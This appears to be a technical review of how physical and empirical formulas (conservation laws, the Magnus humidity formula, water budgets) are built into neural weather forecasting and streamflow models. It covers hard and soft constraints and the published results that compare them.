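# Building physical and empirical formulas into neural weather and climate forecasts: gains and failures

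## Forecasting networks and the formulas put inside them

A neural weather forecasting model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a description of the atmosphere at one moment and returns a description of it some hours later. These models have spread quickly since 2022, and weather centres now run them every day beside older physics-based models, which solve equations for wind, heat and moisture on a grid. A neural model learns from past weather instead of solving those equations, which makes it fast and often more accurate, but its outputs may violate physics or contradict one another. Researchers have therefore built known relations into the models, such as the conservation of mass or a formula that relates humidity to temperature, though some of these relations are far more reliable than others.

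### How a network learns to forecast

A typical case is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running operationally in February 2025. It takes as input two snapshots of the atmosphere, one current and one six hours old (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). Each snapshot contains temperature, wind, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, along with conditions at the ground. The network outputs the state six hours ahead, plus a few quantities, such as rainfall, that it does not use as input. Most of its training examples come from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model.

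In training, the network makes a forecast for a date in the archive, and a loss function scores that forecast against what the archive holds for six hours later. AIFS uses a mean squared error, in simplified form

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is one of the $N$ forecast values, $y_i$ the archived value, and $w_i$ the importance that the developers attach to that variable. The computer then works out the gradient of $L$, that is, how much $L$ would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers $L$. AIFS went through 260,000 such steps in its first phase of training. The gradient has to pass backwards through every operation in the network, so a formula can join the network as long as it is differentiable.

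AIFS is an emulator, a network that learns to reproduce the behaviour of a physical model or, in this case, a reanalysis. Some emulators replace only one part of a model. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021) trained one to replace the part of a climate model that simulates clouds and convection, in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*.

To forecast more than one step ahead, the operator feeds each predicted state back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. A ten-day AIFS forecast takes 40 steps. Many developers also train on short rollouts, which improves long-range scores but blurs the maps. The blurring occurs because squared error penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm was and once where it was not, so a smoothed average has a lower expected error. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that the German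 weather service tried training its own network, AICON, on 24-hour rollouts but stopped because of the blurring.

Networks are also used for postprocessing, the statistical correction of a forecast that a physical model has already made. Zanetta, Nerini and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity*, corrected a regional model's forecasts at 131 Swiss weather stations. The model smooths out the Alps, so it can place a station more than 100 metres too high or too low, and at some stations its forecast pressure was wrong by almost 90 hectopascals (hPa) on average, about a tenth of the total. Postprocessing brought that bias close to zero.

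### Why a small average error leaves room for impossible output

The version of AIFS before the operational one often forecast negative rain. Over much of the globe the correct value is exactly zero, but a network whose output can take any value will scatter around zero. A forecast of −0.1 mm where no rain fell adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, the same as a forecast of +0.1 mm, while missing a 20 mm downpour adds 400. Training therefore does little to remove the small negative values. The same version predicted convective rain, which comes from showers and thunderstorms, separately from total rain, and a map by Moldovan and colleagues shows that its forecasts of convective rain frequently exceeded those of total rain.

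A second everyday example is relative humidity, the water vapour in the air as a percentage of what the air would hold at saturation. The dew point is the temperature to which the air must cool to reach saturation, and any two of temperature, dew point and relative humidity determine the third. Suppose a station measures 20 °C with a dew point of 16 °C, which corresponds to a relative humidity of 78%. A network that forecasts 20 °C, 15 °C and 80% has smaller errors than the plain network of Zanetta and colleagues, whose average errors were 1.4 °C, 1.5 °C and 8.7 percentage points. But air at 20 °C with a dew point of 15 °C has a relative humidity of 73%, so the three forecast values are inconsistent. In fog, an error of half a degree is enough to put the dew point above the air temperature. For example, a dew point of 10.5 °C in air at 10 °C implies a relative humidity of 103%.

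Better training can't remove this inconsistency for some relations, because when several outcomes are possible, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of each variable over those outcomes. Suppose fog has an even chance of lifting by noon. If it stays, the air is at 10 °C with a humidity of 100%; if it lifts, the air is at 20 °C with a humidity of 53%. The dew point is 10 °C either way. The average forecast is 15 °C with a humidity of 76% and a dew point of 10 °C, but the formula relating these quantities gives a humidity of 72% for that temperature and dew point. A network could therefore reach the best possible score and still be inconsistent, since the average of two points on a curve generally lies off the curve. Averaging preserves budgets because they are simple sums, but networks still break them. Without constraints, the emulator of Beucler and colleagues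 could violate conservation laws by more than a plain linear regression did.

### What people build in, and how far to trust it

Definitions and conservation laws deserve the most trust. Convective rain cannot exceed total rain, the planet's mass of dry air stays constant over the days of a forecast, and energy can change form but cannot be created. Calculations that use these laws can still be inexact. A sum over 13 levels, for example, only estimates the contents of a column of air. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysMetrics.Weather* that ERA5 also does not close its water and energy budgets, because incoming observations keep shifting the model's state.

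Close approximations come next. The best known here is the Magnus formula for saturation vapour pressure, the pressure that water vapour exerts in saturated air:

$$e_s = c\,\exp\!\left(\frac{aT}{b+T}\right)$$

The formula for saturation vapour pressure is an approximate solution of a thermodynamic law, the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, with fitted coefficients. The Swiss weather service uses $a = 17.368$, $b = 238.83$ and $c = 6.107$ hPa for temperatures $T$ of 0 °C and above, and a second set below freezing. This gives a saturation vapour pressure of 12.3 hPa at 10 °C and 23.4 hPa at 20 °C. Other coefficients are also in use, and they can give slightly different humidities for the same air.

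The Magnus formula is thus an empirical formula, because its form or coefficients come from a fit to observations and not wholly from physical law. Its range of validity covers the conditions for which it was fitted or tested. Theoretical approximations have limits too. Geostrophic balance, which relates the wind to the pressure gradient, fails near the equator, and Kasteleyn and colleagues exclude the band within 10 degrees of it when they test forecasts. Fitted curves can also help check forecasts: *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) plots forecast humidity against temperature and marks everything above a saturation curve as physically forbidden.

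An index is an empirical formula that combines several weather variables into one number representing a hazard or condition. The Canadian Fire Weather Index uses temperature, humidity, wind and rain to rate how intensely a fire would burn. Indices of cyclone genesis potential combine quantities such as wind shear, humidity and the spin of the lower atmosphere, with coefficients fitted to where and when past storms formed. A heat index converts temperature and humidity into the temperature a person feels. An index's value is exact by definition given its inputs, but it may not track fires, storms or heat stress in a region or climate other than the one used to fit the formula.

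Simplified process models combine exact laws with invented rules. A common river model treats a catchment as a few connected buckets. Rain fills them, evaporation and drainage empty them, and the outflow $Q$ follows a rule such as $Q = kS$, where $S$ is the water in the bucket and $k$ is a coefficient that hydrologists tune to the measured flow. The water balance is a conservation law and holds exactly, but the outflow rule is a convenience, because the buckets don't correspond to physical parts of the catchment.

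Physics-based weather models also combine physical equations with empirical formulas. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Erfani, 2026) describes how they solve equations for the large-scale flow and use empirical approximations, called parameterizations, for processes that are too small to compute or require too much computation. An emulator of such a model learns the parameterizations along with the physics.

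### Soft and hard constraints

The residual measures how far data or a prediction deviate from a formula, whatever relation it describes; in the humidity example it was 7 percentage points. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss when the output violates the formula, which reduces violations but doesn't prevent them. The softly constrained network of Zanetta and colleagues still produced some relative humidities above 100%. A hard constraint is a fixed operation in the network that makes every output satisfy the formula exactly. It can be a formula layer, which computes some outputs from others, or a corrector, which adjusts a complete prediction until a budget or bound holds.

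### Consistent and still wrong

A forecast can satisfy a formula perfectly and be wrong. Beucler and colleagues put the point into algebra, and the simplest case is a budget in which two quantities must add up to a known total. Call the errors in the two forecasts $e_1$ and $e_2$. If the true values obey the budget, the forecast misses it by $e_1 + e_2$, and the square of that is

$$(e_1+e_2)^2 = e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2e_1e_2$$

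The squared-error loss includes the first two terms but not the last. Two errors of +1 give a fairly accurate forecast with a budget imbalance of 2, while errors of +5 and −5 give a bad forecast whose budget balances exactly.

The operational version of AIFS had a new final layer that ruled out negative rain. The model then began to forecast false rain day after day at certain grid points, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, under high pressure and clear skies. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the excess was commonly 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. The new layer did not stop it because it blocked only negative values. The excess came from a false link between soil moisture and rain, which the network had learned because training gave soil moisture too much weight. Slides by ECMWF (2026), under the heading "Rain Pox", connect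 the outbreak to a change in the soil moisture values that ECMWF fed into the network. In the summer of 2025, retraining with the soil moisture weight cut by a factor of 100 removed the problem.

Forecasts can also look more consistent than they should. Hydrostatic balance links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature. ERA5, the reference data, departs slightly from this balance, mostly because of how the dataset is put together. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that the ten-day forecasts of four learned models departed from it less than ERA5 did, which they attributed to the forecasts losing detail through blurring.

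Consistency is still valuable in itself. A flood model that takes in temperature, radiation and rain needs all three to describe the same weather. Consistency matters even more in climate simulations, where Beucler and colleagues warn that spurious energy from an unconstrained emulator could exceed the greenhouse gas warming being studied.

### Where the leading networks stand

Erfani distinguishes models that keep the structure of the physical system from models that treat the weather as a sequence of images and learn its patterns. Most leading networks of 2025 and 2026 forecast step by step, like the first kind, but otherwise have little in common with it. They usually advance all their variables at once, whereas the physical equations would derive some from the others.

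The physics they contain is mostly bounds on output values. AIFS keeps rain and humidity from going negative and holds cloud cover between 0 and 1, but Moldovan and colleagues did not attempt to conserve mass or energy. ECMWF's list of known faults includes cases of rain without cloud. AIFS v2, which ECMWF introduced on 12 May 2026, extends the same bounds to the ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the single forecast now has a more realistic tropical circulation, but that this did not directly improve its scores. AICON, in full operation since 2 March 2026, likewise has a final layer that prevents negative rain values.

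Others try to achieve realism through training. *FastNet* (Dunstan, 2025) presents the UK Met Office's network, which uses a modified loss function to make its forecasts more physically consistent. In its *WeatherNext 2* announcement, Google says that injecting noise into the network keeps forecasts physically realistic. For WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, Google emphasises better data, with live satellite observations as input and weather station measurements in the training.

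NeuralGCM is much closer to the physics. It is a hybrid model in which a conventional solver computes the large-scale flow and networks supply other terms. In tests by Kasteleyn and colleagues on the weather of 2020, it gained atmospheric water at 0.02% a day over ten days relative to the trend in ERA5. Two free-learning networks drifted more, with GraphCast gaining 0.18% a day and Pangu-Weather losing 0.27%. These are older models, and NeuralGCM was helped by surface pressure from ERA5. It also takes about six times as much computing to train as the other two. ECMWF's own physics-based model lost 0.10% a day, so solving the physical equations does not by itself close the water budget.

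## Checking that the data obey the formula

Training data can violate a physical law even when the law is true. ERA5 does not close its water budget, the climate model CAM6 leaves a residual in its own, and rain gauges miss part of the rain. A hard constraint forces the network's output to obey the law, so the network can't match data that break it, however long it trains. Developers can check for this before training by putting the target values into the formula and computing the residual. Most of the evidence on how a large residual affects a network comes from studies of rivers, because hydrologists have compared networks with and without conservation of water on hundreds of catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river).

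### Computing the residual

For a catchment the formula is the water balance, and its residual over some period is

$$r = P - E - Q - \Delta S$$

where $P$ is precipitation, $Q$ is streamflow at the outlet, $E$ is evapotranspiration (evaporation plus the water that plants give off) and $\Delta S$ is the change in water stored as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Hydrologists express all four in millimetres, as a depth of water spread over the catchment. Over a decade $\Delta S$ is usually small beside the other terms. Few catchments have measurements of $E$, but it should lie between zero and potential evapotranspiration, an estimate of what the air could take up if water were plentiful. The long-run difference $P - Q$ should therefore lie in the same range. A river that carries more water than the recorded precipitation supplied points to a faulty record or to water from outside the catchment.

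*Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) makes such a check by comparing the long-run runoff from all the land in a catchment with the discharge at the outlet, using discharge from river gauges, the GloFAS reanalysis and a recurrent network. The network closed the balance about as well as the other two, so requiring exact closure would have held it to a stricter standard than the measurements met. The paper suggests that evaporation from rivers, water sinking back into the ground and human use may account for the gap between runoff and discharge. It also compares two sources for the area of each catchment, which matters because an area that is 10% too small has the same effect on the budget as rain gauges that miss 10% of the rain.

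An overall average can hide large residuals that cancel. A snowy catchment stores water in winter and releases it in spring, so a budget without a snow term can have large errors in both seasons and still balance over the year. Developers should therefore compute the residual separately for each season, each region and the extremes.

The residual also limits how small the error can be. Suppose a hard constraint requires $n$ forecast values to add up to a known total, and the recorded values miss that total by $r$. The closest values that satisfy the constraint spread the difference evenly, so each differs from the record by $r/n$. With two values and a residual of 4 mm, even a perfectly trained network is off by 2 mm in each.

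### Where the residual comes from

Measurements of a catchment's water can fail to balance partly because wind carries rain, and especially snow, past the opening of the gauge. Some flows also go unmeasured, such as groundwater and springs that bring water across the catchment's boundary, and water that people pump out or divert.

Averaging over time, like averaging over possible outcomes, can produce values that violate a nonlinear formula. If air stays saturated while its temperature alternates between 10 °C and 20 °C, the Magnus formula gives vapour pressures of 12.3 and 23.4 hPa, which average 17.8 hPa. At the average temperature of 15 °C, however, the formula gives a saturation vapour pressure of only 17.0 hPa. The relative humidity calculated from the daily averages is therefore 105%, although every hourly value obeyed the formula. Budgets still balance after averaging, provided that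 all the terms cover the same hours.

### How a network conserves water

The usual learned model of streamflow is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads the weather one day at a time and carries a set of memory values, called cells, from each day to the next. Gates, learned functions with values between 0 and 1, control how much each cell takes in, keeps and passes on. The cells have no physical units, and nothing in the network makes them conserve water.

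Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cells into stores of water. In their mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM), precipitation is the only water input, while temperature, sunshine and the characteristics of the catchment merely steer the gates. Each day the network computes

$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's precipitation and $c_t$ is the water in each cell. The shares $i_t$ divide the precipitation among the cells and add up to one. The matrix $R_t$ moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to one, so the total amount of water stays the same. The fractions $o_t$ set how much water leaves each cell, and $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication.

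Two cells might start a day with 10 and 30 mm of water. $R_t$ moves a fifth of the first cell's water into the second, leaving 8 and 32 mm. Then 10 mm of rain adds 7 mm to the first cell and 3 mm to the second, making 15 and 35 mm. If a fifth of the first and a tenth of the second then leave, the outflow is 6.5 mm and 43.5 mm stays. Together these equal the 40 mm at the start plus the 10 mm of rain. Some of the water must evaporate, so hydrologists set aside part of the network, often called the trash cell, for water that never reaches the river.

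Hoedt and colleagues tested the mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) on 447 US catchments. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average flow every time. The median NSE was 0.744 for the MC-LSTM, 0.763 for an ordinary LSTM and 0.676 for the best of ten conventional set-ups. The MC-LSTM did slightly better on the highest 2% of flows, underestimating them by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary LSTM.

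### A gauge that misses a tenth of the rain

Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 400 mm evaporates and 600 mm reaches the river, but the rain gauges record only 900 mm. A mass-conserving network can still produce the correct 600 mm of streamflow by sending 300 mm to its trash cell instead of 400 mm. This moves the whole error into evapotranspiration, which nobody measured.

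A wet mountain catchment leaves no such room. Suppose 2,000 mm of rain falls in a year, 150 mm evaporates and 1,850 mm runs off, but the gauges record only 1,800 mm. Even with no losses, the network can release only 1,800 mm a year in the long run, so it cannot reproduce 50 mm of the river's flow. In general, if $P$ is the true rainfall and $E$ the evaporation, the true flow is $P - E$ and the network can release at most $0.9P$. It therefore cannot match the flow wherever less than a tenth of the true rainfall evaporates.

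Single storms reach this limit more easily, because little water evaporates while they last. If 100 mm falls on saturated ground and 95 mm runs off, the network receives only the recorded 90 mm. It can draw the other 5 mm from storage, but that water is then missing later. An ordinary LSTM can learn to scale up the recorded rainfall.

Adding further constraints, even correct ones, removes the model's remaining freedom to compensate for errors in the data. In the first catchment, fixing the loss at its correct value of 400 mm would lower the simulated flow to 500 mm. Over-recorded rainfall is easier to handle because the model can send the surplus to the trash cell.

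### The test on 531 catchments

In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that errors like these might explain why LSTMs beat traditional river models. Traditional models must balance the water budget even when the data do not, whereas an LSTM can learn the errors in the data. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested the idea on 531 US catchments using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet gives more rain than NLDAS in wet catchments in the eastern half of the country, so at least one of them must be biased.

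They compared an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model (SAC-SMA), a conceptual bucket model. Each network was trained on all the catchments together, with data from 1999 to 2008, while SAC-SMA was calibrated separately for each catchment. The test covered 530 catchments from 1989 to 1999, with one catchment left out because its gauge record had gaps. Besides the NSE, they used the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines correlation with how well a model reproduces the average and variability of the flow. The table gives the median NSE and KGE, and the mutual information for all catchments combined, which measures how much information the simulated flow gives about the observed flow.

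| Model | NSE, Daymet | NSE, NLDAS | KGE, Daymet | KGE, NLDAS | Mutual information, Daymet | Mutual information, NLDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| MC-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SAC-SMA | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The MC-LSTM is also forced to close the water balance, yet it scored almost as well as the LSTM, so forced closure is unlikely to be the conceptual model's main handicap. Conservation accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap in NSE between the LSTM and SAC-SMA with Daymet, and for none of the 0.07 gap with NLDAS. Frame and colleagues concluded that forced closure harms skill but explains only a small fraction of the gap, and they attributed the rest to the structure and equations of conceptual models.

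The size of the harm depends on the measure. The LSTM and MC-LSTM differ in median NSE and KGE only within the margin of error. By mutual information, however, the step from LSTM to MC-LSTM accounts for about two fifths of the gap. Conservation is responsible for at most that share, because the two networks also differ in other ways, such as how they treat unmeasured gains and losses.

The result also depended on the rainfall data. With Daymet, the LSTM had the better KGE in 323 catchments and the MC-LSTM in 208, but with NLDAS the MC-LSTM was better in 282 and the LSTM in 249. Daymet is probably the biased dataset, since SAC-SMA produced too much streamflow across the east with Daymet but not with NLDAS. Even so, both networks scored higher with Daymet. A large residual is therefore a reason to doubt the constraint before discarding the data, because a flexible network can learn a consistent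 bias and still use the information.

A second test, on 484 catchments from 1996 to 2014, gave nearly the same result. Frame and colleagues make an exception for models of the whole Earth system, where small unexplained losses could eventually drain the water cycle.

### Floods larger than any in training

The earlier study *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) tested networks on floods larger than those in their training data. It covered 498 catchments and sorted years by the return period of their highest flow, which is the average time between floods of at least that size. The networks trained only on years whose peak had a return period of five years or less and were tested on years with larger peaks.

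Both networks beat SAC-SMA and the US National Water Model, a process-based model, in those years. But the MC-LSTM did clearly worse than the LSTM, though the two had been close in ordinary test periods. Hoedt and colleagues had found that conservation gave a small advantage on high flows, but they had not excluded large floods from training. The storm example above suggests a possible reason for the reversal. If gauges miss a larger share of the heaviest rain, the conserving network has too little water to reproduce the river's peak flow. The study did not test this explanation.

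### Capping the water loss of one river

Wang and Gupta (2023), in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, reduced the conserving network to a single store. Their mass-conserving perceptron updates the stored water $X$ each day by

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + U_t - O_t - L_t$$

where $U$ is precipitation, $O$ is streamflow and $L$ is the unmeasured loss. Two learned gates set the fractions of $X$ that become streamflow and loss. The streamflow gate depends on how much water is in store, and the loss gate on potential evapotranspiration. Because these gates are simple curves, a hydrologist can read them. For the Leaf River in Mississippi, the trained model releases almost nothing below about 590 mm of storage and a constant 4.8% a day above about 800 mm.

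Wang and Gupta scored each of 40 years separately with a rescaled KGE, on which 0 again means no better than the average flow. They then added a physical rule that the loss may not exceed potential evapotranspiration. The median score fell only from 0.85 to 0.84, but the worst year's score fell from 0.44 to 0.30. The rule is sound for evapotranspiration, but $L$ stands for every loss the gauges do not measure, and potential evapotranspiration is an estimate.

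Their further experiments show that the cap was only part of the problem, as the original loss formula was evidently too rigid to work well under it. With the cap still in place, a more flexible curve for the loss gate raised the worst year's score to 0.54, which is better than without the cap. Letting the loss also depend on stored water raised the fifth-percentile year's score from 0.48 to 0.70.

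Allowing water to cross the catchment boundary, with the cap still in place, brought the worst year's score to between 0.46 and 0.60, depending on the variant. In 1952, the year with the lowest peak flow, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 because the model could add water. A learned correction to the rainfall raised the worst year's score by only about 0.02. It added water on days with more than roughly 130 mm of recorded rain, which suggests that the gauges may miss part of the heaviest rain. For this river, unmeasured exchange with the ground looks like a bigger problem than biased gauges, although allowing that exchange could also make up for other faults in a model with one store.

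### Where conservation helped

Enforcing conservation can make a network's results more stable when it has little training data. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, a preprint reviewed in early 2024, trained networks on one catchment at a time. With three years of data, the constraint made the results more stable across random starting weights in 85% of catchments. When the networks were trained on the driest years and tested on the wettest, it improved how well they transferred in 67% of catchments. One referee objected that LSTMs need many catchments to train well, so the constrained network may have outperformed only a weak baseline.

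*A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) later relaxed the constraint by adding a gate through which water can enter or leave beyond what the rainfall record allows. On 531 catchments, the model outperformed the MC-LSTM but not the ordinary LSTM. Its gains over the MC-LSTM came mainly in the Plains, where it simulated water loss better, and in the West, where the results suggested inflows other than precipitation.

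Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, report a case where even the strict constraint gave better results. They studied a snow-dominated catchment in Colorado, the headwaters of the North Platte River, and trained each network in two ways, on this catchment alone and on 532 catchments together.

| Network | NSE, trained on one catchment | NSE, trained on 532 | Error in total flow, trained on 532 |
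|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 | +30% |
| MC-LSTM | 0.68 | 0.80 | +17% |
| Relaxed MC-LSTM | 0.57 | 0.85 | +10% |

The ranking reverses between the two kinds of training. This is evidence against the referee's suspicion that conservation helps only a poorly trained LSTM, though it comes from a single catchment. After training on 532 catchments, the LSTM still had the highest correlation with the observed flow, at 0.95 against 0.92 and 0.93, but it was weak on flow volume, which a budget limits.

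Wang and colleagues also built versions that divide the catchment into a grid, and these reveal a fault in the strict constraint. The strict version scored 0.76 at the outlet and the relaxed one 0.81. Through its trash cell, the strict version discarded much of the winter precipitation. This loss peaked around February, although the real snowpack kept growing until about April. The strict version then ran short of water when the snow melted in May and June, which is when the relaxed version added water. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* (2025) had also found that perceptrons for many snowy catchments across the United States mostly gained water through the relaxation gate, which made up for the missing snow processes.

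The training set-up may have contributed, because each training example began with empty stores and the strict grid version read only 60 days of weather. A forecast for mid-June therefore started in mid-April, and the budget left out any snow that had fallen before then. Precipitation and streamflow could agree over the year and still be impossible to reconcile within those 60 days. The short window can't be the whole explanation, because the relaxed version read 180 days and its stores did not follow the snowpack any more clearly. The networks trained on 532 catchments read a full year, so the table doesn't show the effect of more catchments separately from that of a longer window.

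### Choosing a hard constraint, a soft one or none

These results suggest that developers should compare the residual with the error of an unconstrained network, although none of the studies tested this rule directly. The comparison should be made for each season and region and for the extremes, over the same time span that the network reads.

- If the residual is much smaller than the error everywhere, a hard constraint costs little and guarantees consistent output.
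- If the residual is about as large as the error but scatters around zero without a pattern, a soft constraint fits better, with a penalty weak enough to tolerate residuals of the usual size.
- If the residual keeps the same sign in some season, region or type of event, the budget probably lacks a term or the data are biased. Developers should first try to repair it, for example with a snow store, a rainfall correction or an exchange with groundwater, and then compute the residual again. If they can't find the cause, they should leave the formula out of the network and use it only to check forecasts.

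Long climate simulations are an exception because they need a closed budget even when the budget in the data does not close. For these simulations, a hard constraint should include an explicit term for unmeasured gains and losses. Developers should inspect that term after training because it will absorb the errors in the data.

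## Computing some forecast variables from others

Developers can add a penalty to the training loss for violating a formula, build the formula into the network as a layer and train the two together, or train a network for some of the variables and calculate the others with the formula after training. The last two methods both give output that satisfies the formula exactly, but the network learns from different errors in each, which affects the accuracy of the calculated variables. Two studies have compared all three methods, one on the budgets of clouds and the other on humidity at Swiss weather stations.

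### Equations for the penalty and the layer

Suppose $n$ formulas relate the $p$ outputs of a network to one another and to its inputs. Inserting a prediction into formula $i$ gives a residual $r_i$. Beucler and colleagues average the squared residuals and add the result to the loss:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2, \qquad L = \alpha\,\mathcal{P} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MSE}$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the forecast. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 0, the network trains only on forecast error, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, it trains almost entirely on consistency.

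For the layer, the network predicts only $p-n$ outputs, $u$, and the layer computes the remaining $n$, $v$. Budgets are linear, so they have the form $Ax + Bu + Dv = 0$, where $x$ is the input and $A$, $B$ and $D$ contain fixed coefficients. The layer solves this for $v$:

$$v = -D^{-1}(Ax + Bu)$$

The layer has no weights of its own. The loss compares both $u$ and $v$ with the data, and the gradient of the error in $v$ passes back through the layer to the weights that produced $u$. When developers instead apply the same formula after training, the loss covers only $u$.

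For example, the net sunlight entering the top of a column of air equals what the air absorbs plus what the surface absorbs. If 300 watts per square metre (W/m²) enter and the air absorbs 70, the surface absorbs 230. Suppose a network predicts the absorption at each of 30 levels with a typical error of 1 W/m², and these errors are unrelated. Their sum has a typical error of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5 W/m², all of which ends up in the surface value. Training only on the levels does not directly penalise the error of the sum. With the layer in place, training also penalises the surface error, which adjusts the weights for all 30 levels so that their errors tend to cancel.

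### The test on clouds

The cloud emulator of Beucler and colleagues takes in 304 numbers that describe a column of air and returns 218, mostly the heating and moistening at 30 levels. They trained it on 42 million columns from a climate model of a planet covered entirely by ocean. The outputs must satisfy four budgets, for energy, water, infrared radiation and sunlight. The network therefore predicts 214 outputs, and the constraint layer uses the budgets to compute the other four: the net sunlight and net infrared radiation at the surface, and the moistening and heating of the lowest level.

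| Method | Mean squared error (W² m⁻⁴) | Mean squared residual (W² m⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network without constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Network with penalty, α = 0.01 | 151 | 38 |
| Network with layer | 152 | about 10⁻⁹ |

A mean squared residual of 90 means that the unconstrained network's budgets were typically off by more than 9 W/m². The layer removed this imbalance and raised the squared error by only 2%. The penalty cut the squared residual by more than half. Larger penalty weights cut it further but increasingly raised the squared error. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the squared residual fell to 3, but the squared error rose to 380, worse than linear regression.

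The layer also made the total heating and moistening of the column more accurate, because that sum appears in the energy budget. It did not improve predictions of the sum's separate terms or of rain.

To test the third method, the researchers trained five networks with a layer and five matching networks without one, and applied the budgets to the second group after training. Each pair had two derived outputs at chosen levels, one for moistening and one for heating, and the layer gave the smaller error for nine of the ten. In one pair, the squared error of the derived moistening was 44 with the layer and 240 without it. Averaged over all outputs, however, the errors of the two methods differed by no more than 3%, because only a few of the 218 outputs are derived. An overall score can therefore hide a poor result for the variables that the formula supplies.

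Even with the layer, the derived outputs had larger errors than the outputs at neighbouring levels. Multiplying their share of the loss by a factor $\beta$ of about 2 reduced the excess error, but a factor of 20 raised the overall squared error to 240. Developers who apply the formula after training don't have this option, because their loss does not include the derived outputs.

### The humidity formula, worked by hand

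Budgets are linear, but many weather formulas are not. Zanetta and colleagues corrected five variables together: air temperature $T$, dew point $T_d$, pressure $P$, relative humidity $RH$, and the mixing ratio $r$, which is the mass of water vapour in grams per kilogram of dry air. Two formulas connect them:

$$RH = 100\,\exp\!\left(\frac{aT_d}{b+T_d}-\frac{aT}{b+T}\right), \qquad r = \frac{622\,e}{P-e}, \qquad e = c\,\exp\!\left(\frac{aT_d}{b+T_d}\right)$$

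The formula for relative humidity is empirical. It divides the Magnus formula at the dew point, which gives the actual vapour pressure $e$, by the Magnus formula at the air temperature. The coefficient $c$ cancels, leaving $a = 17.368$ and $b = 238.83$ for temperatures of 0 °C and above. The mixing-ratio formula follows from the ideal gas law, but it takes its vapour pressure from the Magnus formula with $c = 6.107$ hPa. The Swiss weather service processes its own measurements with the same coefficients, so the training targets should satisfy these formulas almost exactly.

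For air at 25 °C with a dew point of 15 °C, the two fractions are

$$\frac{17.368\times 15}{253.83} = 1.026, \qquad \frac{17.368\times 25}{263.83} = 1.646$$

Their difference is −0.619, so the relative humidity is $100\,e^{-0.619}$, or 53.8%, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The vapour pressure is 17.0 hPa, so at a pressure of 950 hPa the mixing ratio is 11.4 g/kg.

If the network forecasts a dew point of 16 °C instead, the humidity rises to 57.4%, and if it forecasts 14 °C, the humidity falls to 50.5%. An error of 1 °C in the dew point changes the humidity by 6 or 7% of its value. That is about 3.5 percentage points here, more than 6 in fog, and a little more than 1 in air at 20% humidity.

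Errors in the air temperature have the opposite effect. If the air temperature is 1 °C too high, at 26 °C, and the dew point is correct, the formula gives 50.7%. If both temperatures are 1 °C too high, the errors almost cancel and the humidity is 54.1%. If the air temperature is 1 °C too high and the dew point 1 °C too low, the errors add up and the humidity is 47.5%. The accuracy of the derived humidity therefore depends mainly on the error in the gap between the two temperatures, called the dew point deficit.

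### Keeping the dew point below the air temperature

The network of Zanetta and colleagues predicts this deficit directly and passes it through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If $z$ is the number that the network produces, the dew point is

$$T_d = T - \max(0, z)$$

When $z$ is −0.4, the dew point equals the air temperature and the relative humidity is 100%. The dew point cannot exceed the temperature, so the humidity stays between 0 and 100%.

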